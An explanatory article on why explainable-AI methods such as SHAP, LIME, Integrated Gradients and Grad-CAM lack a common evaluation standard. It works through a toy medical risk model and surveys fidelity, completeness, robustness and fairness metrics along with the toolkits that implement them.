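# Why explanations of AI decisions in safety-critical fields lack a common standard of evaluation

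## What is an explanation of a prediction, and by what criteria is it judged?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods for showing why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Many models, especially deep neural networks, compute their outputs using millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell why a model produced an output just by looking at those numbers. A hospital that uses such a model to flag tumours, or a regulator that has to approve it, may still want to know what a prediction was based on. XAI methods typically present their explanations as a coloured map over an image or a short list of influential factors.

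The field has no agreed way to judge whether an explanation is good. In *Unifying VXAI* (2025), Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues found 362 publications on automatic tests for explanations and sorted the tests into 41 groups.

### Feature attribution, and a model small enough to check

A feature is one piece of a model's input, such as a pixel, a word or a lab value. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its importance to one prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu. For images, software usually displays the numbers as colours in a heatmap, or saliency map.

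A toy model shows where such numbers come from. Suppose a hospital estimates a patient's risk from three yes/no features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

f = 0.1 + 0.5·max(x1, x2) + 0.2·x3

Here x1 and x2 are two tests for the same condition, and max takes the larger of the two. One positive test raises the risk by 0.5, and a second adds nothing. x3 is a separate risk factor. The risk is 0.8 for a patient with all three features and 0.1 for a patient with none. How much of the first patient's risk should be attributed to each feature?

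One way to measure each feature's contribution is to remove the features one at a time. Without x1, the risk stays at 0.8 because x2 is still positive. Without x2, it stays at 0.8 because x1 is still positive. Without x3, it falls to 0.6. This method therefore gives the attribution (0, 0, 0.2).

Another way comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to a prediction, his rule starts with none of the patient's features, adds them one at a time in some order, and credits each with the change in predicted risk when it is added. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

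| Order of arrival | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Credit to x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The first test added gets credit for the whole 0.5, so averaging over all six orders gives each test 0.25, and the attribution is (0.25, 0.25, 0.2). Both calculations are correct, but this one ranks the two tests as the most important features, while the removal method gives them no importance.

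### How four common methods produce their numbers

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, applies Shapley's rule to real models. In general form the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i in a random order. A real patient's blood pressure has no "off" position, so SHAP takes v(S) to be the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, put the practical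 limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Beyond that, a version called Kernel SHAP samples some of the sets and estimates the values by weighted regression.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the input by switching random features off. For a photograph, it greys out patches of similar pixels. It records the model's output on each copy, gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and fits a linear formula with few terms to the results. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues require the formula to match the model only near the input, and they concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly nonlinear even there.

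Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, a reference input that stands for the features being absent, such as an all-black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and add up the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to each feature, along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

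The gradient at the input can be misleading on its own. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a one-feature function, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has almost levelled off by x = 1, where its gradient is only 0.034. The feature looks irrelevant if judged by that gradient, but summing the gradients along the path from x = 0 to x = 1 recovers the full 0.993.

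Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on image networks whose layers scan the picture with small filters. The last of these layers produces a stack of small grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM computes how strongly the score for a class such as "dog" responds to each cell of a grid, and averages those responses into one weight per grid. It then adds up the weighted grids and discards negative values. The result is a coarse map, 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper describes, which software enlarges to the size of the image. The map shows regions and cannot single out a pixel.

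### Four criteria, and plausibility

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Completeness has two meanings. Additive completeness means that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its output for the baseline. Coverage is how much of the output can be recovered from the features that an explanation marks as important. Robustness, or stability, is how little an explanation changes when the input, the random sampling or the trained model changes slightly. Explanation fairness is whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people. It differs from the fairness of the predictions because a risk model could be equally accurate for men and women while its explanations describe it well only for men.

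Researchers distinguish these criteria in different ways. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that authors also called fidelity accountability, trustworthiness, descriptive accuracy, transparency and even robustness. The overlap with robustness has a rationale. If an explanation represents the model's reasoning, two similar inputs with similar outputs should receive similar explanations, so a failure of robustness counts as evidence against fidelity. Amengual-Alcover, Jaume-i-Capó and colleagues (2025) nevertheless list fidelity and robustness as separate properties in *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a proposal for health applications. Dembinsky and colleagues sort their 41 groups of tests under seven qualities, which do not include explanation fairness.

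The most important confusion in practice is between fidelity and plausibility. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a human expert expects, whether or not the model works that way. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives the standard example of a heatmap for pneumonia, which is plausible if it highlights the areas of the lungs where a radiologist would expect to see signs of the disease. That comparison doesn't involve the model, so a heatmap can highlight a tumour even when the classifier relied on something else. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, lists image structure and preprocessing among the things that can make a heatmap highlight a lesion without reflecting the evidence the model used.

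Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's fidelity by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need one. They add that an explanation has to account for wrong predictions as well as right ones. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction will often seem unconvincing, so a test that rewards convincing explanations will give it a low score. Their worst case is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false explanation of how the model arrived at it.

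An explanation can match an expert's expectations better without becoming more faithful to the model. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to tell three kinds of brain tumour apart on 3,064 MRI slices, once in the ordinary way and once with an added objective that rewards Grad-CAM maps for staying consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. With the added objective, the hottest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases, up from 27%. Faithfulness showed no such gain. It was measured with three tests that alter the image and record how the output changes, and one result improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Other researchers had already shown that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from information outside the tumour. If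 a classifier relied on that information, a faithful map would have to point away from the tumour, and a radiologist would probably reject it. The experiment covers one dataset, one network design and one random seed, so it provides little evidence of how often localization improves without faithfulness.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested whether heatmaps mark the parts of a chest X-ray that affect a model's answer. They used several models that answer questions about images, hid one small patch of the image at a time, and recorded which patches changed the answer. For three versions of one medical model, MedGemma-4B, the heatmaps correlated slightly negatively with those patches (between −0.05 and −0.17), and on a second dataset the correlation was close to zero. Integrated Gradients did no better on these models. The protocol also compared heatmaps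 with radiologists' outlines, and two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed that part, which shows that the standard could be met.

In a test on chest X-rays, a software measure of how plausible a heatmap looked was nearly useless as a warning of wrong predictions. This weakens one defence of plausibility, that a heatmap need not report the model exactly so long as a strange-looking one alerts the doctor to an error. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, examined 303,768 decisions for each of two models, using X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data and from sites in California and Vietnam. They scored how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and combined the score with the model's own confidence. Adding the score never improved error detection by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is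 guessing and 1 is perfect. For one model, at equal confidence, predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the home hospital but more often right in Vietnam. Concentration on the chest is a crude substitute for a radiologist's judgement, but it is the kind of plausibility that software could monitor.

### Why there is usually nothing to check against

A hospital can check a diagnosis against a biopsy, but there is no comparable check for an attribution because the model's decision process is not directly observable, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes for text models. Researchers therefore judge fidelity through proxies, each with its own assumptions. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when a heatmap looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. Dembinsky and colleagues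 describe four possibilities. A sensible-looking map may come from a sound model and a sound method, or from a flawed method that happens to make a flawed model look sound. An odd-looking map may be a correct report of a flawed model or a wrong report of a sound one. A viewer who goes by appearances reaches the right conclusion in only one of these cases.

Opacity is only part of the problem, since the fully visible formula of the toy risk model above does not determine whether to credit the two tests with 0.25 each or nothing. Removal measures how the prediction would change if the patient lost one feature and kept the others, while Shapley values measure what a feature adds on average across different combinations of the others. Even methods that agree on the baseline and the total to divide can give different results. For the function min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input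 of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to x1, whereas Shapley's rule splits it equally between x1 and x2. Sundararajan and colleagues favour their own method on other grounds but acknowledge that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Sarpong and Commey take the product x1·x2 at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature receives one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), x2 receives everything, because only x2 has changed. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually an ill-posed question. That seems right when an attribution doesn't specify what "absent" means and what the number is supposed to measure. Once those are fixed, a method can still compute the number badly, so some explanations are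 worse than others.

Researchers can also create a partial ground truth. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol in which experimenters plant a known shortcut in a text dataset, such as a word that gives away the label, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether an attribution method ranks that word near the top. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues value synthetic datasets of this general kind for exposing incorrect methods, but say they cannot certify that a method is correct.

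### Tests with people and tests without

The usual vocabulary for evaluating explanations comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), in which Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that the field relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They distinguished three kinds of test. In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations in their real work, such as diagnosing patients, and the researcher measures whether they do it better. In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output from an input and its explanation. In functionally-grounded evaluation, a formula, or metric, scores the explanation without human participants. Automatic tests are cheap and repeatable, but Doshi-Velez and Kim thought them most appropriate after studies with people had validated the kind of model or explanation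 being tested, and they left open which formulas suit which applications.

The papers that introduced the four methods had little agreement on how to evaluate them. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether non-experts could use LIME to pick the better of two classifiers. Selvaraju and colleagues measured how well Grad-CAM located objects in photographs and whether it helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one. Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method using axioms rather than experiments, because every test they could think of failed to separate faults in the data, the model and the method.

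Lundberg and Lee also argued from axioms, and then compared SHAP with people's judgments. In one study, participants read about three men who scored 5, 4 and 0 and together earned $5, because the payout equalled the highest score. Shapley's rule gives the men $3, $2 and nothing. The participants' own divisions agreed with SHAP much better than with the rival methods. Jacovi and Goldberg cite this paper among those that blur plausibility and fidelity. In the paper's defence, the participants knew the payout rule completely, so they were not guessing at a black box. But they were judging how to share credit under a "max" rule, the same rule that joins the two tests in the toy risk model. Their agreement is no evidence that SHAP reports an opaque network correctly.

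Better decisions by users also do not establish an explanation's fidelity, meaning that it accurately describes how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions accompanied by highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Studies with people remain the best evidence that an explanation helps someone, but researchers have to test its fidelity on the model itself.

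Amengual-Alcover and colleagues therefore propose a fixed order for health systems, with the automatic tests first and then the user studies, because a doctor's trust in an explanation is irrelevant if the explanation misrepresents the model. The order is sensible, but it relies most on the automatic tests, which are the least settled step. They note that several research groups have criticised the fidelity metrics available for real data as unreliable.

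## How often are the criteria assessed together, and what keeps evaluations narrow?

Researchers have proposed more than 400 metrics for explanations. In the most detailed count of their use, most of the papers that tested explanations numerically assessed only one or two properties. Neither that count nor two more recent ones shows how many studies tested the same explanations for fidelity, completeness, robustness and explanation fairness.

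### Hundreds of proposals, mostly about fidelity

The figure of 400 comes from a review by Dembinsky and colleagues, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026. They considered 1,459 papers, read 866 in full and kept the 362 that introduced a metric or a variant of one. They call the resulting framework of 41 groups VXAI, for the evaluation of XAI.

Eighteen of the 41 groups aim directly at fidelity, and another three do so in part. Twelve concern plausibility. Eight concern robustness, which the paper divides into continuity (similar inputs should receive similar explanations) and consistency (the same input should always receive the same explanation). The paper's seven qualities do not include completeness, which it describes as too entangled with correctness to measure separately. It treats both as parts of fidelity. The paper also excludes fairness, on the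 grounds that it describes the model's behaviour and not the explanation, which is true of the fairness of predictions but not of explanation fairness.

Thirty-two of the metric groups assess a single quality. Only two assess both fidelity and robustness, and one paper has proposed metrics for one of these groups and two papers for the other. Assessing a single quality isn't a fault in itself, since a metric that measures one thing is easier to interpret and a researcher can always run several metrics on the same explanations.

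The review also provides little evidence of how often researchers assess the criteria together, because its numbers describe the metrics they have proposed. Dembinsky and colleagues excluded papers that only applied an existing metric, so a metric that one team proposed and a thousand teams used would count once.

### How researchers use the metrics

The best source on how the criteria are used in practice is an older review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2022). It covers 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining a model, drawn from twelve leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2020. The review checked each paper against twelve properties of a good explanation, called Co-12 because all their names begin with "Co". Correctness means fidelity ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness means "the whole truth". Continuity and consistency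 cover robustness, and coherence means plausibility. The other seven mostly concern an explanation's size, format and fit to the user. None of the twelve involves comparing groups of people.

A third of the 312 papers offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few example heatmaps. Another 58% (about 181 papers) tested their explanations quantitatively, but 73 of these tested only one property, often coherence. Overall, coherence and output-completeness (how well the explanation accounts for the model's output) were tested most often, followed by correctness. Authors were therefore more likely to check that an explanation matched what people expected than that it matched the model.

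Studies with people were less common, appearing in 22% of the papers. Of those studies, 23% recruited domain experts, or about one paper in twenty overall.

These figures are at least six years old, and Nauta and colleagues found that the share of papers with quantitative tests rose slightly over the period. The conferences they chose are selective, so practice elsewhere may have been worse. They recommended choosing several tests that together cover as many of the twelve properties as possible, which few papers in their sample had done.

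*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a newer and much larger count, which covers only tests with people. Of 18,254 XAI papers searched, 253 mentioned terms such as user experiments and 128 (0.7%) contained a human evaluation, compared with 22% of the conference papers. Differences in search method probably explain much of this gap. The newer search covered the whole field rather than twelve conferences, and it relied on keywords, so it would have missed studies that described their participants in other words. In both counts, most papers did not test whether their explanations help people.

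### What the toolkits cover

Researchers who want to run several tests no longer have to program them all. Quantus, a software package that Hedström and colleagues released in 2022, provides metrics in six families: faithfulness, robustness, localization, complexity, randomization and axiomatic metrics. Reviews have adopted this scheme too, including *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a survey of models that combine several kinds of data.

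*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) introduced a package for tabular data that includes explanation fairness. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) built a smaller set of nine metrics and ran it on about 50 tabular datasets. *xai_evals* (Seth, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) described a package for both tables and images.

| Toolkit | Fidelity | Completeness | Robustness | Explanation fairness |
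|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | 12 metrics | Additive completeness, among the axiomatic metrics | 12 metrics | None |
| OpenXAI | 8 metrics | Not a separate criterion | 3 metrics | Gap between two groups on any of the 11 metrics |
| BEExAI | 6 metrics | Coverage, counted as fidelity | 1 metric | None |
| xai_evals | Several metrics | Coverage | Sensitivity to noise | None |

OpenXAI is the only one of the four with a test of explanation fairness. It averages a metric separately over the majority and minority groups, then compares the two averages. In principle this works for all eleven of its metrics, but Agarwal and colleagues report fairness results for only one, a fidelity metric.

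Their benchmark also shows why it matters to test more than one criterion. It covered six attribution methods, plus a control that assigns importance at random, on eight datasets. On a perturbation test of fidelity, the best methods were plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The robustness test measured how much an explanation changes relative to a small change in the input, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. Integrated Gradients averaged 1.95, while LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad all fell between roughly 10 and 15, the same range as the random control. Someone who tested only fidelity could reasonably choose LIME and never learn that its explanations were about as unstable as random numbers. The size of the difference may depend on the settings, since the benchmark used one chosen configuration per method.

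### The same words for different things

Two papers that report the same criterion may not have measured the same thing. "Completeness" is the worst case. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that authors use both "completeness" and "fidelity" as synonyms for faithfulness. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) places completeness among the axiomatic metrics, which test formal properties of the method. Nauta and colleagues separate completeness from correctness, but one of their tests for completeness is called "fidelity" and measures whether the explanation gives the same outputs as the model when used in its place.

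"Coverage" has a similar problem. For Dembinsky and colleagues, it means only that the method returns an explanation for every input, whether or not the explanation recovers the model's output. A method that always returned the same useless heatmap would have perfect coverage by this definition.

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) defines an explanation as robust only if different methods with the same goal produce it. By that definition, the attributions for the toy risk model are not robust, because removal and Shapley's rule give different results for the two tests, even though each method returns the same numbers every time. Nauta and colleagues classify agreement between methods under coherence, along with plausibility.

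"Sensitivity" can be a desirable or an undesirable property of an explanation, depending on the paper. In BEExAI it is the robustness metric, and a low value is good because it means small changes to the input barely alter the explanation. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* uses the word for randomization tests. In one such test, the experimenter scrambles the model's learned parameters and checks that the explanation changes, as it should if it depended on the model.

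The documentation of xai_evals shows how such confusion can reach a user. Other researchers abbreviate the scrambling test as MPRT, for model parameter randomization test. Seth and colleagues expand the letters as "Mean Pixelwise Robustness" and give a formula for the average change in the model's output when single pixels change. The formula contains no attributions, so every explanation of a given prediction would receive the same score. Their formula for maximum sensitivity has the same defect. The software uses Quantus to compute its image metrics, so the values may be correct even where the description is wrong.

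The package's description of sufficiency, a coverage metric, reverses which scores are good. Sufficiency is the model's full output minus its output when only the marked features remain. In the toy risk model, keeping x1 and x3 preserves the full risk of 0.8, a difference of 0, while keeping only x3 leaves 0.3, a difference of 0.5. Lower scores are therefore better, as Shanklin and colleagues state, but Seth and colleagues present a high score as good.

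Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a spring 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre. Timo Speith presented early results from a review of 160 publications, in which he found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating XAI systems. Many were synonyms or overlapped, so a researcher can't tell whether anyone has tested a method's robustness just by searching for the word "robustness".

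### Metrics and methods arrive together

Dembinsky and colleagues observe that researchers usually introduce a metric in the same paper as a new explanation method. This made the metrics hard to find. A search of three databases returned 673 articles, but only six ended up in the review, while following up references yielded 317. The contrast somewhat overstates the problem, because the team had designed the database search mainly to find earlier surveys.

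The arrangement lets authors choose a test that their method will pass, though this does not prove that they do. Some cases are close to circular. Methods that search for the smallest change that would reverse a prediction often optimize for small, realistic changes, and their developers may then use the same qualities to evaluate the result. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a metric may stop being a reliable check once a method optimizes for it. The team that built the xai_evals package also developed DlBacktrace, one of the methods the package supports.

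A metric can also favour a method when the evaluators have no stake in it. The OpenXAI benchmark compares explanations of logistic regression models with a "ground-truth" explanation. On a credit dataset, three gradient-based methods ranked every pair of features in the same order as the ground truth. SHAP did so for 60% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random numbers. The gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients, so a ground truth made from the coefficients guarantees the gradient-based methods a perfect score. SHAP also accounts for how far each feature's value is from what is typical, so it can rank the features differently without being wrong. This is one reason fidelity metrics disagree about the same explanations.

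Independent replication would expose tests that suit only the researchers who designed them, but Nava Tintarev said at the Dagstuhl seminar that XAI has few replication studies.

### Missing group labels and missing pass marks

Testing whether explanations are fair requires data on who belongs to which group. OpenXAI can compare men and women because its real-world datasets are tables about people that include demographic columns. Software can't make such comparisons on an archive of X-rays that records neither the patients' sex nor their age.

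Many standard test datasets do not describe people. The two ready-to-use examples in BEExAI contain Boston housing data and Kickstarter projects. Sithakoul and colleagues chose their other datasets from existing benchmarks, citing the number of rows and features and how well models could predict the outcome. Those criteria are sensible for comparing fidelity across methods, but they don't ensure that the data can be split by sex or ethnicity. Neither the OpenXAI paper nor the VXAI review counts how many datasets lack group labels, so it is hard to say how much of the neglect of explanation fairness is due to missing labels.

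Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good score. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, treat a "huge difference" between two groups as evidence of unfairness but don't specify how large that is. The robustness score of 1.95 for Integrated Gradients is clearly better than 10, but a bank can't tell from the metric whether 1.95 is good enough for loan decisions.

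Without a pass mark, a method can only do better or worse than its rivals. Authors can then report the criterion on which their method leads, and nobody can say that it failed on another. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing every score with that of a random or naive explanation. This would expose explanations that are useless because they do no better than random numbers, but an explanation that does better may still be too poor to rely on.

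### What a robustness test costs

Some criteria are also much more expensive to test than others. Sithakoul and colleagues say that they included fewer metrics for robustness than for fidelity partly because computing attributions for many altered inputs takes so much computation. (They also consider robustness easier to measure, so that one metric is enough.)

A small calculation shows the scale. Suppose that a method explains an image by hiding 128 patches one at a time, and also runs the model once on the intact image. That takes 129 model evaluations. A robustness test might make 20 slightly altered copies of the image and compute a new explanation for each, which takes another 20 × 129 = 2,580 evaluations. The other criteria need far fewer:

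| Test of one explanation | Extra model evaluations |
|---|---|
| Additive completeness: compare the sum of the attributions with the change from the baseline | 1 |
| Coverage: keep only the marked patches | 1 |
| Fidelity: remove patches in 20 steps | 20 |
| Robustness: explain 20 altered copies | 2,580 |
| Explanation fairness: average existing scores by group | 0 |

At 10 milliseconds per evaluation, explaining 1,000 images with one method and one model takes about 21 minutes. Adding the robustness test brings the total to 7.5 hours. A benchmark that compares eight methods on 50 datasets repeats that work hundreds of times.

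The amount of computation depends heavily on the method. Grad-CAM needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, so explaining 20 copies takes little computation. Nor can the amount of computation explain why authors skip the other criteria. Once a study has its fidelity scores and group labels, comparing the groups requires no further runs of the model.

### What researchers say is missing

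The Dagstuhl seminar brought together 20 researchers from AI and human–computer interaction, two fields that tend to evaluate explanations differently. Stumpf and colleagues identify three challenges: balancing technical rigour with users' needs, developing consistent metrics for the chosen criteria, and fitting both to the situation in which someone will use the explanation. The participants started from an existing list of criteria and found it too focused on computation. Specialists in human–computer interaction also found many of the criteria poorly defined or hard to interpret, which makes it hard for them to weigh one against another.

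Most of the criteria the participants wanted to add concern people. They include trust, whether users rely on a system when they should, how well a person and a model perform together, mental effort, and satisfaction with the explanation. In its report, the group still recommends technical tests of fidelity and stability before any study with users, much as Amengual-Alcover and colleagues propose for health systems.

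The report discusses fairness mostly as something an auditor would use explanations to investigate, for example in a system that screens job applicants. It does not list explanation fairness among the missing criteria. This leaves a gap in the hiring example, because an auditor who studies explanations to find discrimination could miss it if the explanations were less accurate for the group being discriminated against.

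The participants wrote that it is "rarely feasible to optimize for all criteria simultaneously" and that evaluators should set priorities according to the use. For audits, they chose fidelity, stability, the auditor's actual understanding of the system, the auditor's trust in it, and explanations for as many cases as possible. Setting priorities is reasonable, but evaluators still need to assess the criteria together. An evaluator who accepts less robustness in exchange for more fidelity has to measure both on the same explanations to know how much robustness is lost.

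Technical evaluation is also divided by type of explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues found that researchers rarely apply a metric to more than one or two types, even when it would suit others. Of the 41 groups of metrics, 25 can evaluate feature attributions. Only two have been used on explanations written in ordinary language, though Dembinsky and colleagues think another 15 could be adapted.

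## How is fidelity measured, and why do its measures disagree?

Most tests of fidelity change the input and measure how the model's output changes. If an explanation marks a feature as important, changing that feature should affect the output more than changing the others. Researchers have turned this idea into many formulas, and two formulas can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sometimes this happens because one of the formulas is bad, but more often the formulas measure different things that are all called "fidelity".

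### Removing the important features, or keeping only them

DeYoung and colleagues proposed the simplest pair of tests in 2020, for language models. Both start from R, the set of features that an explanation marks as important:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only R)

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both measure coverage. Comprehensiveness is how much the output falls when the tester removes R, so a high score is good, whereas a low score is good for sufficiency.

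The toy risk model, f = 0.1 + 0.5·max(x1, x2) + 0.2·x3, shows how the two can conflict. A patient with all three features has a risk of 0.8. Shapley's rule gives the attribution (0.25, 0.25, 0.2), and removing one feature at a time gives (0, 0, 0.2). If each explanation is limited to its top feature, the removal explanation is x3. In the Shapley explanation x1 and x2 tie, and we can choose x1.

| Explanation | Top feature | Risk without it | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Risk with only it | Sufficiency (low is good) |
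|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | x1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| One-at-a-time removal | x3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The removal explanation scores better on comprehensiveness, and the Shapley explanation scores better on sufficiency. A positive x1 is enough to produce most of the patient's risk, but removing it wouldn't change the risk, because x2 has the same effect. Removing x3 would lower the risk, but x3 alone produces little of it. The formula is known and the arithmetic is exact, so measurement error can't explain the disagreement.

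Naming one feature is an arbitrary cut-off, so DeYoung and colleagues also average their scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Samek and colleagues (2017) did something similar for images. They divided each picture into regions of 9 by 9 pixels, replaced the regions with random values in order of importance, and averaged the fall in the output over all the steps. The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

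AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [ f(x) − f(x without its top k regions) ], for k = 0 to L

The deletion curve of Petsiuk and colleagues (2018) is nearly the same test. It sets pixels to zero and measures the area under the curve, so a low score is good. Their insertion curve reverses this by starting from a blurred copy of the image and restoring the most important pixels first. A good explanation recovers the original output quickly.

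The result can depend on how many removals the curve covers. Removing features from the toy model in the Shapley order (x1, x2, x3) takes the risk from 0.8 to 0.8, 0.3 and then 0.1, an average fall of 0.3 across the four values. The removal order (x3, x1, x2) takes it from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.6 and then 0.1, an average fall of 0.275. The Shapley explanation therefore scores worse after one removal but slightly better over the whole curve.

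The OpenXAI toolkit uses a gentler version called the prediction gap. It adds random noise to the top k features instead of removing them, and averages the absolute change in the output:

PGI = average of | f(x) − f(x with noise on its top k features) |

A companion score, PGU, adds noise to all the other features, which should barely change the output. PGI uses absolute changes, so a feature scores well whether disturbing it raises or lowers the output, whereas comprehensiveness increases only when the output falls. Small amounts of noise keep the input realistic but can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. For the function 1 − e^(−5x), a little noise at x = 1 would barely change the output, so the only feature would look unimportant.

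### Testing the size of each attribution

All of these tests use only the order of the features. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also tests the numbers:

infidelity = average of [ Σ φᵢ·Iᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

Here, I is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input, and φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. The sum is the change in output predicted from the attributions, and the term in round brackets is the actual change. A perfect score is 0.

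The tester chooses how to draw I, and this choice can determine which explanation scores better. Suppose that I removes one feature of the toy model at a time, each with equal probability. The attribution (0, 0, 0.2) scores a perfect 0, because the measure repeats the calculation that produced it. The Shapley values score 0.042, because they predict falls of 0.25 for x1 and for x2 that do not happen. Now suppose that I removes any of the seven possible sets of features, again with equal probability. The one-at-a-time attribution's score worsens to 0.071, because it predicts no change when x1 and x2 are removed together, but the risk falls by 0.5. The Shapley values do better, at 0.036.

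Bhatt and colleagues (2020) use a correlation, which they call faithfulness correlation, instead of a squared error. They replace random sets of features, all of the same size, and correlate the sets' summed attributions with the resulting falls in the output. Doubling every attribution would leave this score unchanged but would worsen a perfect infidelity score.

### What it means to remove a feature

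An X-ray with black squares on it is unlike anything in the training data. If the model's output falls, the squares may have hidden important evidence, or the model may be reacting unpredictably to a strange picture, and we can't tell from the fall alone which happened.

In *DocXEval*, a benchmark for models that read scanned documents, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tried to choose replacements that cause less of this trouble. They replaced a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the features with each candidate, such as a blank token or an average image, and measured the drop in the model's performance. For each kind of input, they kept the candidate that caused the smallest drop. They reasoned that every candidate removes information, so any extra drop probably comes from the strangeness of the resulting input. This is sensible when the candidates remove equal amounts of information,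 but a blurred image might cause only a small drop because the model can still recognize what is in it.

The replacement also determines what the score means. Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the population average, random training examples and blurred copies among the common choices. In the toy model, x3 has a comprehensiveness of 0.2 if the tester replaces it with 0. If the tester instead uses a typical patient's value, and most patients have x3, the replacement changes nothing and the comprehensiveness is 0. Both scores are correct, but the first compares the patient with somebody who has no risk factors and the second with a typical patient.

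When features are correlated, the result also depends on how the tester replaces the missing ones. The tester can choose replacement values independently of the remaining features, or choose values that are likely given those features. Sarpong and Commey note that Shapley values computed in these two ways agree only when the features are independent. Filling in likely values keeps the input realistic, but the tester must first estimate how all the features depend on one another.

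If features x1 and x2 are redundant, a test that removes one feature at a time treats both as irrelevant, even when the replacement for the removed feature is perfect. Removing groups of features would reveal their joint effect, but there are usually too many groups to test more than a sample.

### Changing the model instead of the input

Hooker and colleagues (2019) dealt with strange inputs by training a new model on them, so that they were no longer unfamiliar. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the pixels that an explanation ranks as most important from every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls. A large drop suggests that the deleted pixels carried useful information.

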